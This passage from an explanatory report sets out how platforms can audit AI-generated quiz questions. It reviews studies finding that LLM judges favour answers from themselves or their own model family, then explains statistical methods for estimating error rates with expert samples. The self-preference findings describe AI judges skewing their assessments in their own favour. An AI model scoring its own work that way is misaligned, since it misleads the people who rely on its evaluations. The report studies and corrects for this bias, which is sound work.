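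Knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't seem to matter much either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer doctors' questions and then rank all eight answers. When the answers were unlabelled, each judge placed its own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did. When the researchers labelled every answer with the model that wrote it, the gap fell slightly, to 1.15.

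A second explanation is that judges favour predictable text, even without recognising it as their own. Also in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whether or not they had generated it. Text from the judge itself or from other models in its family is usually predictable to it.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied judges' preference for text from their own family in four families of open models. The geometric mean of the probabilities a judge assigned to tokens was about 0.50 for text from its own family and 0.25 for text from another. Adjusting for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove predictability caused the preference, because a judge might find good answers more predictable.

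Style seems to contribute to judges' preference for their own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite competing answers in a single style. Before the rewriting, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers a win rate 18.7 percentage points higher than a panel of neutral models did. Afterwards, the gap was 7.2 points.

The third explanation is that a judge may favour a model trained on the judge's own output, which researchers call preference leakage. Many developers train models on text that other models wrote. Preference leakage could affect a platform that trains a small model on GPT's quiz questions and then uses GPT to judge the small model's output, even though the two models have different names. The audit log should therefore record which models' output the generator was trained on, if the platform knows.

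### A better answer or a biased judge

A strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best. The table shows three of the judges that Ansari and colleagues tested on 620 questions. The first two numeric columns are calculated from the published results. Position 1 is the highest.

| Judge | Average position it gave its own answers | Average position from the other seven judges | Difference |
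|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but this does not by itself show extreme bias, because the other judges also ranked them best. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its own answers was three times as large as Claude's. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, but still slightly higher than the other judges did.

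Awuni and colleagues show that differences in answer quality can distort a simple measure of whether judges favour their own family. Their judges chose between pairs of answers. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers in 62.0% of comparisons and the other families' answers in an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16 points, while the Yi judge showed no gap. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers compared different judges on the same family's answers, both the Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the others, while Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others.

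*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Judges were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at answering.

### Adjusting for human ratings

If people have rated the same answers, a researcher can estimate how much extra a judge gives its own family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a formula that, leaving out some details, is

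judge's score = *d* + *b* × human rating + *g* (if the judge wrote the answer) + *f* (if a relative wrote it)

Here *d* reflects how lenient the judge is towards all models, and *b* reflects how closely it follows the human ratings. The term *g* captures any bonus the judge gives its own answers, and *f* captures any bonus it gives answers from other models in its family.

Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored the answers, and three trained people rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

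The bonuses were small, at around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But that was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a bonus could decide which came first. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed more self-preference when scoring factual and logical correctness than when scoring most other qualities, which is more worrying for auditors.

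This method depends on good human ratings. If the judge detects a real difference in quality that people miss, the formula counts it as bias. All three human raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28, where 1 is perfect). The results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models.

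### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to separate this from favouritism. The researchers first had a judge choose between its own wrong answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked again. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

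Across 37,448 comparisons, this control explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remainder was not statistically significant in about half of the experiments. The researchers also repeated the 2024 news-summary experiment. On one set of articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average of 49% of its vote and other models' inferior summaries about 67%, which is the opposite of self-preference. That result rests on only 59 cases, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

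Some judges' preferences were much stronger than the average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65% of its vote, 23 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. MMLU is the closest of these tests to a quiz, and seven of the eleven judges still showed significant self-preference on it.

The control also helps explain a disagreement about model size. Chen and colleagues found much less self-preference in large models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. But a weak model that votes at random gives its own answers about half the votes. If those answers deserve only 8%, the model appears to overrate them by 42 points. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same data, the pattern reversed. The table shows the average share of the vote that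 Qwen2.5 judges gave to the worse of two answers. The middle percentage column is calculated from the other two.

| Parameters (billions) | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The larger judges were less likely to choose a bad answer of either kind, but they were clearly worse at rejecting their own.

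### The evidence from 2026

The strongest evidence of a family effect comes from the experiment by Awuni and colleagues in September 2026. Every judge compared every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 8.4 percentage points for Gemma, 7.6 each for Qwen and Yi, and 3.4 for Llama. Adding human verdicts to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. However, the models were a generation or two old, and their judgments were unstable. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

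Ansari and colleagues provide the best evidence on current models. All eight judges favoured their own answers, and removing the scoring rubric made no clear difference. But doctors had not finished checking the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol might sometimes have been right to rank its own answer higher than the other judges did.

A June 2026 analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues found no evidence that judges favoured their own model family when scoring answers to health questions in three Indian languages. After adjustment for human scores and ratings from unrelated judges, the difference was at most 0.035 standard deviations, well within chance. Only Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models had written the answers, so the analysis couldn't test for the GPT and Claude effects that Spiliopoulou and colleagues had reported.

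*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, June 2026) used GPT, Claude and Gemini judges to decide whether chatbots responded safely to prompts involving risks to children. The chatbot failure rates from each judge showed no strong sign of favouritism, but an analysis of 7,489 decisions that adjusted for each judge's strictness and each chatbot's record did find some. If unrelated judges would reject a response 30% of the time, a judge from the same family as the chatbot would reject it about 23% of the time. This favouritism hardly changed how the chatbots compared with one another.

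Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. A model was only 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose its own text than the other models' choices would predict, a difference that chance could explain. But all five models strongly favoured generated text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest.

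Self-preference may matter less when a judge only has to recognise a short correct answer. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), models judged answers taken from a passage. Llama 3.1 8B showed little preference for its own answers, and judges favoured related models even less. The MMLU results suggest that this may not hold for every question with a definite answer.

### How half a point can change the choice of generator

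We found no direct test of whether judges favour quiz questions, hints or explanations from their own model family. In the Savaal study, GPT-4o judged questions it had written, but there were none from another model family for comparison. An auditor therefore has to rely on results from other fields.

In this invented example, a platform is choosing between two question generators and has a judge score four questions from each on a five-point scale. The judge belongs to the same model family as Generator A and adds half a point to each of A's scores, but it scores Generator B's questions fairly.

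| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A, fair score | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Generator A, judge's score | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Generator B, both scores | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Generator B is better by 0.2 points, but the judge scores A 0.3 points higher, so the platform chooses the wrong generator. The order of A's own questions doesn't change, so a teacher who has time to check only A's two weakest questions can still use the judge's scores to find them.

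Half a point is probably a large bonus, but any bonus above 0.2 would reverse this choice. In *Re-Search* (2026), judges rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. One judge also scored every generator about 1.2 points higher. That leniency doesn't affect the comparison if the same judge scores both generators, but it would dominate the comparison if each generator had a different judge. Leniency also makes raw scores a poor measure of self-preference. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judges that Ansari and colleagues tested scored their own answers from 0.75 points lower to 0.67 points higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, yet still ranked them more than two positions higher than the other judges did.

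Audits that compare generators, such as a test of whether to switch to a new model, are the most exposed to self-preference. It can also distort results against a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, two of A's questions should pass, but the judge passes three, so A's failure rate looks too low. When questions from both generators go into one review list, self-preference can also change which ones an expert checks. If the expert has time for the three weakest of the eight questions, A's third question should be among them, but the judge's scores put B's third question there instead. Using any model as judge to compare generated questions with a teacher's own is risky, because of the shared preference for generated text that Żatuchin describes.

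Ranking items from a single generator is safer as long as the judge gives each item about the same bonus, but it may not. Among the medical answers, self-preference was weaker when a model's answer was longer than usual. If a judge gives a larger bonus to more predictable wording, a flawed but plainly worded question could rank above a sound one with unusual wording.

The simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to either generator. If that isn't possible, the platform can use one judge from each family and have both score all the questions. Suppose a judge from B's family adds half a point to B's questions and scores A's fairly, giving A 3.7 and B 4.4. Averaging the two judges' scores gives 3.95 for A and 4.15 for B, which restores the true gap of 0.2. The bonuses cancel exactly only because they are equal, and real judges differ widely. But if each judge prefers its own family's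 generator, the platform at least knows not to rely on either judge alone.

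## Combining the signals with an expert-checked sample

Averaging two judges' scores can reduce favouritism, but it can't reveal an error that both judges miss. Confidence scores, ratings and answer statistics have the same limitation. To estimate how many errors remain, an expert has to read some items that none of these signals flagged.

### Why some checks must be random

In the earlier bank of 1,000 items, the signal left 875 unflagged, and 20 of those were wrong. Suppose an expert who doesn't know this checks a random 100 of the 875 and finds two wrong. That suggests about 18 wrong items among the 875. The estimate is rough, since two in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 7%, or 2 to 62 items. But checking only the flagged items would give no estimate of how many unflagged items are wrong.

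The simplest audit takes a random sample of the whole bank. If 10 of 200 items are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percentage points either way. The size of the bank hardly matters, so 200 items say almost as much about 100,000 items as about 10,000. But halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

A bank can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If a share *r* of the items is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random items is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 200 is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 wrong items in a bank of 10,000.

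### Correcting a judge's count

A judge model can check every item, but the share it flags is usually not the share that is wrong. Suppose a judge flags 8% of a bank, and expert labels show that it catches 60% of wrong items and clears 95% of good ones. If *r* is the true error rate, the flags consist of 60% of the wrong items and 5% of the good ones:

0.08 = 0.60*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives

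*r* = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.55 ≈ 5.5%

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in the judge's two accuracy figures. In their simulations, this margin included the true value about 95% of the time, while a margin around the raw count almost always missed it.

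The correction is fragile because small changes in the accuracy figures can change the result a lot:

| Wrong items caught | Good items cleared | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 93% | 1.9% |
| 60% | 97% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 95% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 95% | 4.0% |

An auditor with 200 random labels would have only about ten wrong items to use in estimating the share of errors the judge catches. If the judge caught six of the ten, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. With so few labels, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 6 points, twice that of simply counting the errors in the same 200 items.

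A very accurate judge can make the correction worthwhile. The formula from Lee and colleagues implies that, if 5% of items are wrong, a judge must catch about 96% of the wrong items and accept about 96% of the good ones before the correction beats a direct count. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

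Using accuracy figures from another subject or generator can be worse than using none. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two LLM judges marked two models' answers to difficult exam questions. The denominator of the correction, 0.55 in the example above, ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 in mathematics and from 0.09 to 0.53 in biology. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

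Both judges were much better at marking one model's biology answers than the other's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that assumed each judge was equally accurate on both models put Gemma 3 behind by 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. Both margins of error excluded a tie, so the wrong ranking appeared statistically significant.

### Prediction-powered inference

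Prediction-powered inference is usually a safer way to use a judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. For an error rate, the estimate is

expert's rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate in the whole bank − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose an expert finds that 10 of 200 random items are wrong (5%). The judge flags 15 of the same 200 items (7.5%), but 8% of the whole bank. The sample therefore seems to contain a slightly smaller share of suspicious items than the bank, so the estimate should go up a little. In the original method from 2023, *λ* is 1, which gives 5.5%. A later version, PPI++, chooses *λ* to make the margin as small as possible. Here, *λ* would be about 0.39 and the estimate 5.2%.

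The next table compares the methods for that judge, assuming 200 random labels and a true error rate of 5.5%.

| Method | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Expert's count alone | ±3.1 |
| Correction formula | ±6.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | ±3.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 0.39 | ±2.8 |

With the best *λ*, the judge improves precision about as much as 50 extra expert labels would, but a *λ* of 1 makes the estimate less precise than the expert's count alone. If the judge is close to useless, PPI++ sets *λ* near zero and relies on the expert. PPI++ can still fail. In Fiedler's biology test, it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

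The correction formula does have one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs labels from the material under audit. The formula still works if a new batch contains more errors than the labeled sample, provided that the judge catches faulty items and clears correct ones at the same rates as before.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) tested a similar method on 25,996 school essays that people had already scored. ChatGPT's scores averaged about 4.4, compared with 2.86 for the human scores. The corrected estimate, which used human scores for only 30% of the essays, was 2.85.

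They also tried stratified sampling, which divides the material into groups and takes a random sample from each. Grouping the essays by ChatGPT's score and by length reduced the variance of the estimate by about 21%, compared with a single random sample of the same size.

### An audit of 10,000 items

In this invented example, a platform wants to know how many of its 10,000 quiz questions have wrong answer keys. The auditor makes a fixed list of the questions, including any that teachers have hidden. A judge from another model family solves each question without seeing the key, and the platform computes a confidence score for each key. The auditor then divides the questions into three groups, and experts check a random sample from each.

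| Group | Items | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated wrong in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed (judge's answer differs from the key) | 500 | 150 | 45 (30%) | 150 |
| Low confidence (judge agrees with the key) | 1,500 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 150 |
| No warning | 8,000 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 66 | 460 |

If the questions are already in use, the auditor can add those where the strongest students prefer another option to the disputed group.

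Experts found wrong answer keys in 66 of the 600 questions they checked, or 11%, but this overstates the error rate because they checked a larger share of the suspicious groups. To correct for this, the auditor weights each checked question by the number of questions it represents. Experts checked 300 of the 8,000 questions with no warning, so each of those represents about 27, while each disputed question they checked represents about three. The weighted total is 460 wrong keys, or 4.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

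A plain random sample of 600 would have had nearly the same margin, 1.6 points, but would have found only about 28 wrong keys instead of 66. The extra checks help here mainly by finding more errors to fix.

The group with no warnings contains the most wrong keys and accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty in the estimate, so checking only a handof these questions because they look safe would be a mistake. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that assigned fewer human checks to groups where the automatic scores implied little variation. For one question-answering system, the rule cut the checks in the highest-scoring group from 25 to 5, although people found that 23% of those answers lacked support. The mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%.

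Liu and colleagues, like Mozer and colleagues, recommend starting with a sample from each group in proportion to its size. An auditor who checks suspicious groups more heavily should still check a large sample of the rest. Using too many groups can leave too few labels in each. With 100 labels spread over 40 groups, one of Liu and colleagues' designs left 30 groups with only two labels each.

The auditor can also use the expert labels to measure how well each signal works, but only by applying the same weights. After weighting, the judge catches 150 of the 460 wrong keys, or 33%, compared with 45 of 66, or 68%, in the unweighted sample. Low confidence catches another third of the 460, and both signals miss the remaining 160. The judge also disputes about 350 of the 9,540 correct keys, or 3.7%.

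The judge disputed 5% of the keys, close to the estimated error rate of 4.6%, but only because its 350 false alarms roughly cancel the 310 errors it missed. If the true error rate doubled to 9.2%, the share of disputed keys would rise only to about 6.3%, so an auditor who tracked the judge's raw count would badly underestimate the change.

The weighted estimate doesn't need the correction formula, because it counts only expert verdicts and uses the judge only to form the groups. The auditor could still apply prediction-powered inference within each group, but the gain may be small. After Liu and colleagues divided their items into ten groups by score, the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by 1% to 5%.

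After fixing the 66 wrong keys, the platform can have experts read the other 350 disputed questions, which should contain about 105 more wrong keys. Following Fiedler's advice on reporting, the auditor should publish the margin of error and the judge's catch and clear rates, and say how many expert labels they are based on and which model's output the experts labeled.

### Reviewers should judge first

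The audit depends on experts noticing errors that the judge missed, and seeing the judge's verdict can make that harder. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to decide whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. In some rounds, participants saw a verdict from GPT-4, either alone or with its reasoning. The researchers chose the examples so that the verdict was right 80% of the time.

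| Participants' error rate | No AI | AI verdict | Verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, when the AI was wrong | 52% | 66% | 75% |
| Other adults, when the AI was wrong | 54% | 76% | 80% |
| Tutors, when the AI was right | 25% | 21% | 16% |
| Other adults, when the AI was right | 22% | 13% | 12% |

With AI help, the tutors made fewer mistakes when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70% without AI to 73% with the verdict and reasoning, still below the AI's own 80%. They also spent about ten seconds on each example instead of seven, because the reasoning took time to read.

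For an audit, a small gain in accuracy doesn't make up for repeating the judge's mistakes. If experts accept wrong keys because the judge approved them, the audit will underestimate the error rate and overestimate the judge's accuracy. When tutors saw only the AI's verdict, the share of its mistakes they avoided fell from 48% to 34%. If detection fell by a similar proportion in the group with no warnings, experts would find about four wrong keys instead of six, and the estimate for the whole bank would fall from 460 wrong keys to about 407.

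The experiment is only a rough guide because judging praise is more subjective than checking a physics answer. Also, three quarters of the AI's mistakes were wrong rejections, while the main danger in an audit is a wrong approval. Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when people commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's. But hiding the AI's verdict until people have given theirs takes little effort and keeps it from influencing their label.

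An expert checking the trolley question would first work out the answer, 24 metres, then see the key of 12 metres and record a verdict. The platform should mix the three groups and hide the confidence score, student ratings and judge's answer until it has saved that verdict. If the expert later changes the verdict, the log should keep both versions. The auditor should also reopen some items on which the expert and judge agreed, because reopening only the disagreements would tend to move the labels towards the judge's answers.

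### Disagreement and cost

Experts make mistakes too, and wrongly rejecting good items can distort the estimate even if it happens rarely. Suppose 5% of the keys in a bank are wrong, and an expert misses a tenth of them and rejects 2% of the correct ones. The measured error rate would be 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%.

A second expert should recheck every item that the first called wrong and a random share of those that passed, without seeing the first expert's verdicts. Chen and colleagues used two experienced tutors to label the examples for their experiment. The tutors agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.76), and a learning scientist settled their disagreements.

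Some disagreements have no clear answer, such as whether a question is too easy for the course. The auditor can report the error rate twice, once counting those questions as wrong and once as acceptable. In the audit of 10,000 questions, a single disagreement in the group with no warnings changes the estimate by about 0.27 percentage points, because that question represents 27 others. The auditor should also report wrong answer keys separately from problems with level or wording, on which experts are more likely to differ.

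If each check takes four minutes, the 600 checks take 40 hours, and a second reading of the 66 rejected items and a tenth of the others adds about eight. Reading the whole bank would take 667 hours. Finding one more wrong key would take about 13 minutes among the disputed questions, 40 minutes among the low-confidence ones and more than three hours among the rest.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

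*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method for a platform that wants to keep the error rate below a chosen level while leaving as many items unchecked as possible. Experts label a random sample. For each possible confidence threshold, software uses the sample to compute a cautious upper limit on the errors that would remain if nobody checked the items above that threshold. The platform chooses the lowest threshold whose limit meets its target, and experts check every item below it.

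Candès and colleagues tested the method on texts that GPT-4o had labeled, such as headlines about global warming. They set a target of at most 5% wrong labels overall, with 95% probability. The method met the target and saved experts from labeling 14% to 28% of the texts, depending on the dataset. Accepting labels whenever GPT-4o's stated confidence was above 90% left 10% of the headline labels wrong. On a dataset of news articles, the saving rose from 14% to 42% when they added Claude 3.7 Sonnet and sent each article to the model expected to be more reliable.

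The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, including the labels that experts supplied. Experts labeled about 72% of the headlines, so an overall error rate just under 5% could mean that about a sixth of the unchecked labels were wrong. Some other methods limit the error rate among only the accepted items. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge searches the web when its confidence is low and gives no verdict if its confidence stays low. This keeps the error rate among its verdicts below a chosen level.

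A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a particular level of accuracy on new answers. Alves and Vermeersch found that a platform could accept 62.1% of answers at 95% accuracy, but they chose the threshold on one sample and gave no guarantee that this accuracy would hold for new answers.

No method can make a weak signal find more errors. Suppose the platform in the example wants at most 1% of its 10,000 keys to be wrong. Checking and fixing all 2,000 disputed and low-confidence questions would still leave about 160 wrong keys. To get down to 100, experts would also have to check about 3,000 of the other questions, bringing the total to half the bank. Much of this work is needed because the signals are weak. According to a formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a perfect signal would let the platform reach 1% by withholding just 3.6% of the questions.

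An overall guarantee can also hold when one subject has a high error rate. If 4% of 9,000 history questions and 14% of 1,000 physics questions are wrong, the question bank as a whole meets a 5% target, but physics students get a much less accurate quiz. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tries to solve this problem by setting separate thresholds for different groups.

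### Repeating the audit when a model changes

If the platform replaces only the judge, it can use the existing expert labels to measure how many errors the new judge catches. But if it changes the generator or the generator's instructions, experts have to check a sample of the new questions, because the old labels describe different content.

A threshold can also stop working when the material changes. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the accepted answers was still above the target in 14 of 16 cases.

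Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, propose random checks in every batch instead of a single calibration at the start. They tested this on a model that labeled cells in microscope images, where the mix of cells changed from one region to the next. Experts reviewed a random 10% of each batch, and the system used their labels to adjust its threshold for the next batch. The cumulative error rate stayed below the 10% target, and up to 70% of the cells needed no expert review.

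A quiz platform can do the same with each week's new questions, but a small sample may miss even a large change. If a new generator doubled the error rate from 4.6% to 9.2%, 200 random checks would show a statistically significant increase only slightly more than half the time. 400 checks would show one about 80% of the time.
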